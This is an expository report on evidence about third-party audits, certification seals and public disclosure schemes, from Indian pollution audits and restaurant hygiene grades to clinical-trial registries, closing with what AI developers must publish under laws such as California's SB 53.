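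Certifiers have a reason to resist pressure from the developers who pay them, because a certificate is worth little if buyers stop believing it. This reason is strongest when there are only a few well-known certifiers, but it has not always been enough. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Strobl and Xia on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

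Such comparisons leave room for other explanations, since the two agencies may differ in many ways. Duflo and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing who chose and paid the auditors for a random half of a group of factories.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, although auditors needed certification, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

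Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and audit prices supported this claim. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. In the comparison group of 240, nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers and the Board changed four things:

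- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings. Half of these back-checks took place within about ten days of the audit.
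- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at comparison plants, which were under the ordinary audit system. They did not warn the auditors that this could happen. For particulates (soot and dust from the boilers), auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit, and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

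The clustering in Gujarat existed mainly on paper, whereas refrigerators bunched at the Energy Star threshold because manufacturers had redesigned them. Someone who saw only the audit reports could mistake the first pattern for the second.

#### What the auditors and the factories did

In the comparison group, 29 per cent of audit readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new system this fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Better auditors joining does not fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned and paid centrally.

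Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39 per cent of plants just inside the particulate limit, whereas the back-checks found 14 per cent there.

The factories under the new system then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had not submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

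The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty comparison plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reason to think the readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions in pollution came mostly from the dirtiest fifth or so of plants, many of which remained over the limit. This matches how the Board punished violations, since accurate reports exposed the worst polluters to much harsher penalties than plants slightly over the limit. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70 per cent of the Board's actions when pollution was more than ten times the limit,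 but under 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

#### How far the result carries

The plants were assigned to groups at random, so selection cannot explain the difference between the groups. This is the strongest evidence so far that changing how firms are checked changes how they behave. But it covers only one Indian state for two years, and back-checkers might have begun to collude with auditors if they had stayed in the job longer.

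The design also cannot separate the effects of the four changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors might simply keep the higher pay and not improve their work. Back-checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to be known as lenient. The clearest sign of a separate effect is for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new system declined through the first year and jumped at the start of the second, exactly when the bonus began, but this comparison was not randomised.

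Many registries would also lack Gujarat's compulsory audits and its powerful regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment. A factory has less reason to clean up if a truthful report leads to no penalty.

The extra checking was inexpensive. The researchers put the scheme's cost per plant at about $1,300, including pollution equipment, and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The flat fee did not deter auditors, who volunteered for more work than was available.

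Yet in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) concludes that having a public body appoint private auditors of AI developers would reduce conflicts of interest, but that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays and limit the supply of audits. An appointed auditor could still sell the developer other services. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would keep the developer as the client but bar lead auditors from owning shares in it. The choice of who hires the auditor also arises for California's registry of AI auditors, which a later section describes.

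### The TRUSTe privacy seal

The law required factories in Gujarat to be audited, but websites can choose whether to carry a privacy seal. The strictness of the check therefore affects which sites apply as well as how they behave. TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold the best-known seal, which assured visitors that a site followed its own privacy policy. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for it.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million of the most popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited each site automatically. The software entered a different email address in every sign-up form to see which forms led to junk mail, and installed every download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman sat on the company's advisory board.

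| | Sites | Share rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |

About 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites carried the seal, against 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so seeing it should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious. Certified sites still did worse after Edelman allowed for traffic and compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

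Eco-labels were easier for good producers to earn than for bad ones, but TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' assessments of themselves, so a bad site could pass about as easily as a good one. Bad sites also had more to gain from a seal, since well-known retailers hardly need one to reassure customers. Edelman's historical data fit this account. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. Both figures rely on later ratings of the sites, so they would miss any change in a site's behaviour.

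TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This last objection has some merit, because a site can send hundreds of emails a week without breaking its privacy policy. If every certified site did have to improve, the seal could have made each member better while still attracting sites that were worse than average. However, TRUSTe did not publish evidence of what the changes were, and a site could have met the requirement by only rewording its policy.

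TRUSTe's later record weakens the defence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and 2013. The FTC approved a final order that forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe also paid $200,000. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

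#### Stricter checks and smaller lists

The obvious remedy is a stricter check, though a rival seal shows how much that can demand of applicants and the certifier. The Better Business Bureau, an American business association, required applicants for its BBBOnLine privacy seal to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It then evaluated each site in detail. In Edelman's data, only three of the 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, about 1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent of other sites. With so few certified sites, the difference could be chance.

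The BBBOnLine privacy seal programme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and later closed to newcomers. The Better Business Bureau's other seal involved less scrutiny and had some 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal. Strictness may not have been the only reason so few companies held the privacy seal, since the Bureau was also slow. But a voluntary scheme that checks thoroughly has to charge more, take longer or turn more applicants away.

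A small, reliable list can help buyers, but it does little to change the firms that stay off it. In Gujarat, stricter checking did not cause plants to drop out. About 70 per cent submitted an audit each year under the new system, compared with 74 and then 64 per cent in the comparison group. A registry can come closer to keeping firms enrolled under strict checks if buyers or the law require listing, as American hospitals found when federal payments depended on certified software.

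### When the threat of delisting works

A product can pass honestly and get worse afterwards, when its maker changes a supplier or switches to a cheaper part. Surveillance deters this if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

expected penalty = chance of detection × loss if detected

Suppose a maker sells 10,000 refrigerators a year and could save $10 on each by using thinner insulation, a gain of $100,000. Delisting would cost it $600,000. If the certifier re-tests a random 10 per cent of models each year and always spots the fault, the expected penalty is $60,000, so cheating is profitable. Cheating becomes unprofitable once the certifier re-tests more than one model in six. The certifier could instead keep testing 10 per cent and raise the loss above $1 million, for instance by making the maker repair every unit already sold. Haier America accepted a similar obligation in a 2010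 settlement with the Department of Energy, agreeing to repair four freezer models free of charge.

Delisting alone may cost a maker much less than $600,000. In Houde's data, the refrigerators that lost the mark in 2010 sold for only a few per cent less for about 12 weeks. On 10,000 refrigerators a year at $1,000 each, a 3 per cent cut for 12 weeks comes to about $69,000. A 10 per cent chance of losing that much would probably not deter a maker from saving $100,000, though lost sales and rebates would add to the loss.

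Targeted re-tests raise the chance of detection where cheating is most likely, so Energy Star also re-tests models that have failed before or that rivals have complained about. Random re-tests are still necessary because a maker with a clean record and inattentive competitors would otherwise face almost no risk of being caught. Wrongly delisting honest makers gives them a reason to leave, so the three extra units and the right to dispute a result help keep them on the list.

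The Gujarat back-checks were very likely to catch an auditor who lied often. Each reading had a 20 per cent chance of being re-measured, so an auditor who falsified ten had an 89 per cent chance that at least one would be checked, if the draws were independent. By contrast, Edelman found that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. Its membership lists add up to roughly 10,000 site-years over that period, so a site's chance of losing the seal was about one in 5,000 a year.

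TRUSTe also had to choose between a member's fee and its own rules each time it considered revoking a certification. Energy Star's certification bodies depend on fees as well, but they only report failed re-tests. The EPA, which collects no fee from the manufacturer, decides whether the product stays on the list. The Congressional Research Service notes that the March 2026 agreement transferring the lead on Energy Star to the Department of Energy does not cover how certification testing might change.

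## Does publishing results change behaviour when no mark is awarded?

The EnergyGuide label gives every refrigerator model's running cost without awarding a mark, whereas Energy Star lists only the models that pass. Governments also publish results for factories, water suppliers, restaurants and surgeons without certifying any of them. The law usually makes everyone take part, which avoids the main difficulty in the eco-label studies, where good producers could select themselves onto the list. But producers have no mark to win, so publication has to give them some other reason to improve.

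Publishing results could change behaviour in three ways. Buyers may switch to better producers, which costs the others money. Reporters, investors or regulators may put pressure on whoever looks bad. Managers may also learn from the figures that their plant or hospital is doing badly, and fix it even if nobody outside notices. Registry designers need to know which of these happened in earlier schemes, because publishing for buyers is pointless if they have no choice of supplier, while managers can learn from figures that hardly anyone else reads.

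### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window showing their hygiene inspection grade. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners had not seen grades posted there.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the county's inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' sales-tax records. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent and cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent.

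The fall in hospital admissions mattered most, because scores could rise without kitchens getting cleaner. An inspector who knows that a low grade will hurt the owner may become more lenient. Jin and Leslie used the fall in admissions to argue that the improvement was real.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's illness finding in 61 per cent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Ho and colleagues reproduced the finding with Jin and Leslie's data, which covered 1995 to 1999, but found another explanation when they extended the hospital records to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

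In the mid-1990s, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases were still falling when grading began, including in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
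| Los Angeles (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's analysis on the rest of southern California, as if that region had introduced grades in 1998. They found an apparent effect about as large as the one for Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie had also assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. After correcting this and using southern California as the comparison, Ho and colleagues found no effect of the grades.

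Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintain that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of the state. They accept that the difference is insignificant when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Such spillovers are possible, since a restaurant chain might apply the same kitchen rules everywhere, but they do not explain why cases began falling well before 1998, and Ho and colleagues tested for them and found none.

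Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so it still seems likely that diners responded to the cards, giving owners a reason to want a better grade. Without the hospital result, though, the higher scores could reflect either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Few people check a refinery's emissions before choosing a brand of petrol, so a register of factory pollution has to work mainly through people who are not customers. A 1986 American law requires manufacturing plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed toxic chemical to report how much of it they release, but does not limit the releases. The EPA publishes the reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

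Reported toxic releases in the US fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, and many policymakers credited the Toxics Release Inventory. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that nobody had tracked these releases before 1987. It is therefore impossible to check whether they were already falling.

Investors might have put pressure on polluters. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the firms whose share prices fell most on the day their figures became public later cut emissions more than others in their industry. But every firm's figures came out on the same day, so anything else that moved the market that day could have affected many of them at once. Bui argues that such studies wrongly treated each firm's share price as independent evidence. After correcting for this,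 Bui found no significant market reaction for oil companies, though that does not settle the question for other industries.

Bui also linked refineries' reports to confidential census data on what each plant used, produced and spent on pollution control. The refineries had become much cleaner without switching to unlisted chemicals or making different products. However, toxic releases were lower at plants that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, and also depended on how strictly the local area regulated it. Much of the improvement was therefore a by-product of conventional rules that would have existed without the inventory.

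Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for reducing toxic releases. Bui concludes that if disclosure contributed, it most likely did so by giving state and local governments information they could use to regulate. States that set targets may differ from the rest in other ways, so the effect of the targets is less certain than that of the air-pollution rules.

### Water suppliers and their annual reports

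Households cannot change their water supplier, which makes American water reports a good test of whether publication can work without buyers. A 1996 law required every supplier that serves a community all year to produce an annual report listing any breaches of the drinking-water standards. The rules for distributing it depend on how many people the supplier serves:

| People served | What the supplier must do |
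|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Provide the report on request |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it, for example in a local newspaper |
| 10,000 or more | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online |

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Having to mail their reports led the larger suppliers to reduce their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. The effect on violations that threaten health was somewhat stronger.

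Massachusetts alone has too few suppliers of each size to compare the different ways of distributing a report. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, therefore used national records of health-related violations from 1990 to 2001. They matched suppliers on either side of each size threshold that had similar features and past violations, then compared how their violations changed after the first reports in 1998.

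Disclosure reduced violations by about a third, and the reduction lasted for at least the four years observed. Mailing the report or posting it online added little that could be measured reliably. But every supplier had to write a report, so the study had no comparison group without disclosure.

Baker and colleagues considered why a supplier with captive customers would respond. Lost sales are an unlikely reason because, although people can buy bottled water, drinking accounts for only about 3 per cent of household water use. Political pressure is more plausible, because about half of the suppliers in the sample are publicly owned. But such pressure would probably vary between communities, and the effect did not differ with customers' income, race or politics.

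They think it most likely that collecting and reporting the data taught suppliers about their own operations, which led to lasting changes in how they operated. They had no data on what happened inside the suppliers, so they reached this explanation by eliminating the others. It also doesn't explain why staff had not learned the same things from the test results they were already collecting. Perhaps managers pay more attention to violations when they have to sign a public list of them.

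Improving the published figure could have made the water worse in another way. Chlorine and similar chemicals kill bacteria but also form by-products that may cause cancer, and a supplier might add too much because the public worries more about bacteria. Baker and colleagues checked whether by-product violations rose where bacterial violations fell, and found no rise.

### Surgeons and their sickest patients

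In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, the same year Pennsylvania published rates for hospitals and surgeons. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, because surgeons who took the hardest cases would otherwise look the worst.

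Risk adjustment can use only what is in the records, and surgeons know more about their patients than the records show. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2 per cent die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10 per cent die. The records don't distinguish the two groups, so the published death rate is 3.6 per cent. If the surgeon turns away ten of the sicker patients, the rate falls to 2.9 per cent with no improvement in skill. If those ten patients have a 20 per cent chance of dying without surgery, expected deaths among the original 100 rise from 3.6 to 4.6.

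*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) reports that something like this happened. The study used Medicare records to follow elderly heart-attack patients from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. This avoided relying only on patients whom doctors had chosen for surgery, since doctors do not choose who has a heart attack. The study compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

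After the report cards were published, a heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 per cent. The increase was entirely among healthier patients (those who had not been in hospital in the previous year), and it did not measurably improve their health. Angioplasty, which opens arteries with a small balloon, became less common among both healthier and sicker patients.

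Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 per cent, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5 per cent. More of them also died, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

Dranove and colleagues then looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier researchers had done. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point in this group, so the report cards seemed to have worked. Those researchers had credited better care, but Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the healthier mix of patients. In an earlier survey that they cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for the operation.

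The report cards also had some good effects. Sicker heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as better on average, and other researchers found that some poorly rated hospitals had changed how they treated patients. The data end within four years of the first publication, too soon to show whether the weakest surgeons would improve or stop performing the operation.

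Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, not only those who have an operation. A hospital then could not improve its figures by refusing to operate. The equivalent for any registry is to choose who or what gets tested instead of leaving that choice to the producer.

### Did conduct change, or only the figures?

The people who produce the published figures often have a stake in them, so a figure may improve because they have changed how they record or calculate it. This objection applies to some extent to most of the schemes above.

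Factories report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations at the EPA's pollution monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always coincide with similar drops at the monitors. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses, so a mismatch does not prove that a plant misreported, but it makes the 45 per cent fall less convincing.

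Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, sent a reporter to investigate reports of alarming emissions of cancer-causing chemicals in Portland. The reporter found that the data, which the polluter itself had reported, were wrong.

A New York hospital could improve its adjusted surgical death rate by recording more of its patients' illnesses, because the state used those records to calculate how many deaths to expect. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from 6.9 to 17.4 per cent in two years. They estimated that changes in recording explained about two-fifths of the fall in the state's adjusted death rate.

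The water data are better but still imperfect. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on to the EPA only 76 per cent of health-related violations. These errors would make the comparisons less precise without favouring either side, unless suppliers that had to publish their reports also became more likely to have their violations left out. Suppliers can also influence the result by how they take samples. Large suppliers broke the rule on bacteria if more than 5 per cent of a month's samples tested positive. A supplier with three positive samples out of 40 was therefore in violation, but could get back within the limit by taking 20 more samples that month if all were clean. Earlier research in Massachusetts had found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid violations. Baker and colleagues could not check this nationally because they would have had to collect paper records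 from more than 46,000 suppliers.

Researchers can partly answer the objection by measuring something producers do not record about themselves, as Dranove and colleagues did with later hospital admissions. A registry can also influence producers before any results exist, by making them say in advance what they will measure.

### Clinical-trial registries

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, often by comparing it with a placebo. A trial registry lists these trials rather than the drugs that pass them, so a listing does not mean that the treatment works. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in the United States in 2000.

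Doctors and researchers wanted registries because drug companies could withhold unwelcome results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit accusing it of suppressing results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. A doctor who read only the published trials would not have known that results were missing.

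Prospective registration means recording a planned trial before it starts. The entry describes the treatment, which patients may take part and the primary outcome, which is the main measure researchers will use to judge the treatment. It may also list secondary outcomes. Anyone can then check the registry to see whether a finished trial has reported results, and compare the entry with the published article to see whether the primary outcome has changed.

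Switching matters because researchers usually measure many outcomes. Suppose a drug is useless and each outcome has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes and can choose their main one afterwards, at least one will show a significant benefit about 40 per cent of the time. In practice outcomes are related, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5 per cent.

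#### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for signs that registration had changed results. They examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and all 25 published from 2000 onwards had.

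| Result on the primary outcome | Before 2000, not registered in advance | From 2000, registered in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57 to 8 per cent. Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the fall. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with another active treatment, which would have made a benefit harder to show. Companies helped pay for nearly all of the later trials or supplied the drugs, which should have made favourable results more likely.

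The trials' main outcomes did change, and many of the early trials measured things that are relatively easy to shift, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. But the paper's tables show the same pattern without those trials. Among trials whose main outcome was death or a serious event such as a stroke, seven of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 did afterwards.

The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the registered trials. In 12 of the 25, a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

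Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in designing the trials. These changes probably explain some of the fall, but they would not explain why so many trials succeeded only on secondary measures.

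Registration made the published results less favourable, and probably more accurate, without improving any treatment. In most of the other schemes, producers had an incentive to make their figures look better. Published results may get worse after a registry that works like this one opens, and officials should expect that before they judge it.

#### Changed outcomes

A registry entry reveals a switched outcome only if somebody compares it with the article. Ben Goldacre, a British doctor and researcher, led the COMPare project, which made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. The team reported in 2019 that, on average, the articles had correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes set in advance and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. The articles also included an average of about five new outcomes per trial that were not declared as additions.

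The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. Editors and reviewers were best placed to make the comparison before publication, but they often did not, even though the information was available.

#### Late and missing results

Journals are one of two sources of pressure that have pushed researchers to use the registries. Since 2005 a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials that were not registered before enrolling patients (*Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, 2012). Researchers need publications for their careers, and they reacted immediately. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, reported that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005.

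The other pressure came from a 2007 American law that requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not enforce this requirement until a 2016 rule allowed it to fine sponsors who fail to report.

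In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that owed results under the rule and found that 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because they have staff whose job is to satisfy regulators.

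The FDA was slow to use its powers. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. More than four years after the rule took effect, it had not fined anybody. A sponsor that ignores a notice can be fined up to $10,000 a day, but that is little threat if the FDA almost never sends notices.

The newest figures come from *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025), which covers 1,091 trials at seven universities. The trials' main data collection ended between 2014 and 2017. About 64 per cent had registered in advance, and 46 per cent had posted results in a registry. Within five years, researchers had made results public somewhere, mostly in journals, for 81 per cent of the trials. The median trial had only 50 participants, and the law did not apply to all of the trials.

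Few sponsors used the results section when the law did not require it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021) counted 1,468 trials, about nine in ten of those due to report, that had ended more than 13 months earlier and still had no results on the site. By its count, American law required results from only four of them, though a 2020 court ruling extended the law to older trials and probably raised that number. Some of these trials may have published their results in journals or other registries.

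Goldacre (2015) argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* for routine audits that would hold individuals as well as institutions to account. With a registry, such audits take little work, because software can compare each trial's completion date with the date its results appeared. This comparison isn't possible for trials that were never registered.

### Where publication worked

The water reports were easier to compare than the results of most other schemes, because each supplier counted breaches of the same legal limits. Restaurant scores depend more on the inspector. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten American jurisdictions and found serious problems with grading in practice, including wide differences in how New York's inspectors scored. The Toxics Release Inventory counts pounds of different chemicals, so a plant that cuts a large amount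 of a mild chemical can appear to improve more than one that cuts a small amount of a very poisonous one. The transparency scores for AI developers, covered in the next section, may also be hard to compare.

Readers also need to be able to act on the figures. *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018) reports an experiment in San Francisco with Yelp, a restaurant-review site. Showing hygiene scores on the site cut customers' interest in buying from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut it by another 9 per cent, and those restaurants became less likely to get a second alert. The scores were already public, so the effect came from showing them where people choose a restaurant.

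A neighbour who looks up a chemical plant has fewer options, and usually cannot tell whether the amount released is dangerous. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, in the *California Law Review*, argues that environmental disclosure rules have largely failed to change conduct, and that those with legal consequences show the most promise. The refineries Bui studied fit that argument. The water suppliers fit it only partly. The reports listed breaches of enforceable limits, but those limits had existed for years before violations fell.

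For publication to change behaviour, withholding a result must also have consequences, and it may have none when disclosure is voluntary. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a scheme that let restaurants choose whether to display their grades, found that some of the best restaurants did not display their A grades, while weaker A restaurants and the better B ones displayed theirs. The researchers suggest that the best restaurants felt no need to prove themselves. If so, diners could not treat a missing card as a bad sign, which made it easier for poor restaurants to hide their results.

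The Los Angeles scheme dealt with this by making the card compulsory, and the medical journals did so by refusing to publish unregistered trials. The journals' rule was easier to enforce than the FDA's deadline, because an editor can check for registration before accepting an article, while the FDA has to pursue a sponsor after the trial is over. Enforcing New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software, also covered in the next section, depends on noticing employers who have published nothing.

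## What AI developers must now publish, and what it has changed

AI developers mostly publish their safety documents on their own websites, in formats they choose, so a missing document is harder to spot than a missing entry in a trial registry. The main documents are the safety framework and the system card. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a stated threshold. A system card accompanies one model and describes the tests run on it and its known risks.

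Companies began publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. Twelve had done so by early 2025, most of them after a group of developers promised to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The laws that followed apply mainly to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Many of the developers they cover were already publishing, so the number of documents is weak evidence of the laws' effect.

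### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who must comply | What the public can see | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and a report on each new model | No routine outside check; the Attorney General can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | The state; no compulsory outside evaluator |
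| Illinois's AI safety act, signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | An independent auditor, every year |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the largest models that have signed it | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| EU database of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring | An entry for each system | Mostly the provider itself |
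| China's filing rules, from 2022 and 2023 | Online services that could influence public opinion | Lists of registered algorithms and approved services | The internet regulator |

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), each developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

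Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Their report on each model must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

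The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). SB 53 sets no thresholds or safeguards of its own, so a developer can comply with the law while committing to very little. The developer can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

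Some of the most important information stays private. Developers must publish a report only when they make a model available to others. Large developers must assess the risks of models they use internally, but they send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them under the state's records law. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain each redaction as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

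According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a large developer that fails to publish, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue.

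The penalty also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promises to test whether each of its models could help someone make bioweapons breaks the law if it skips a test, but one that promises to test "where appropriate" probably does not.

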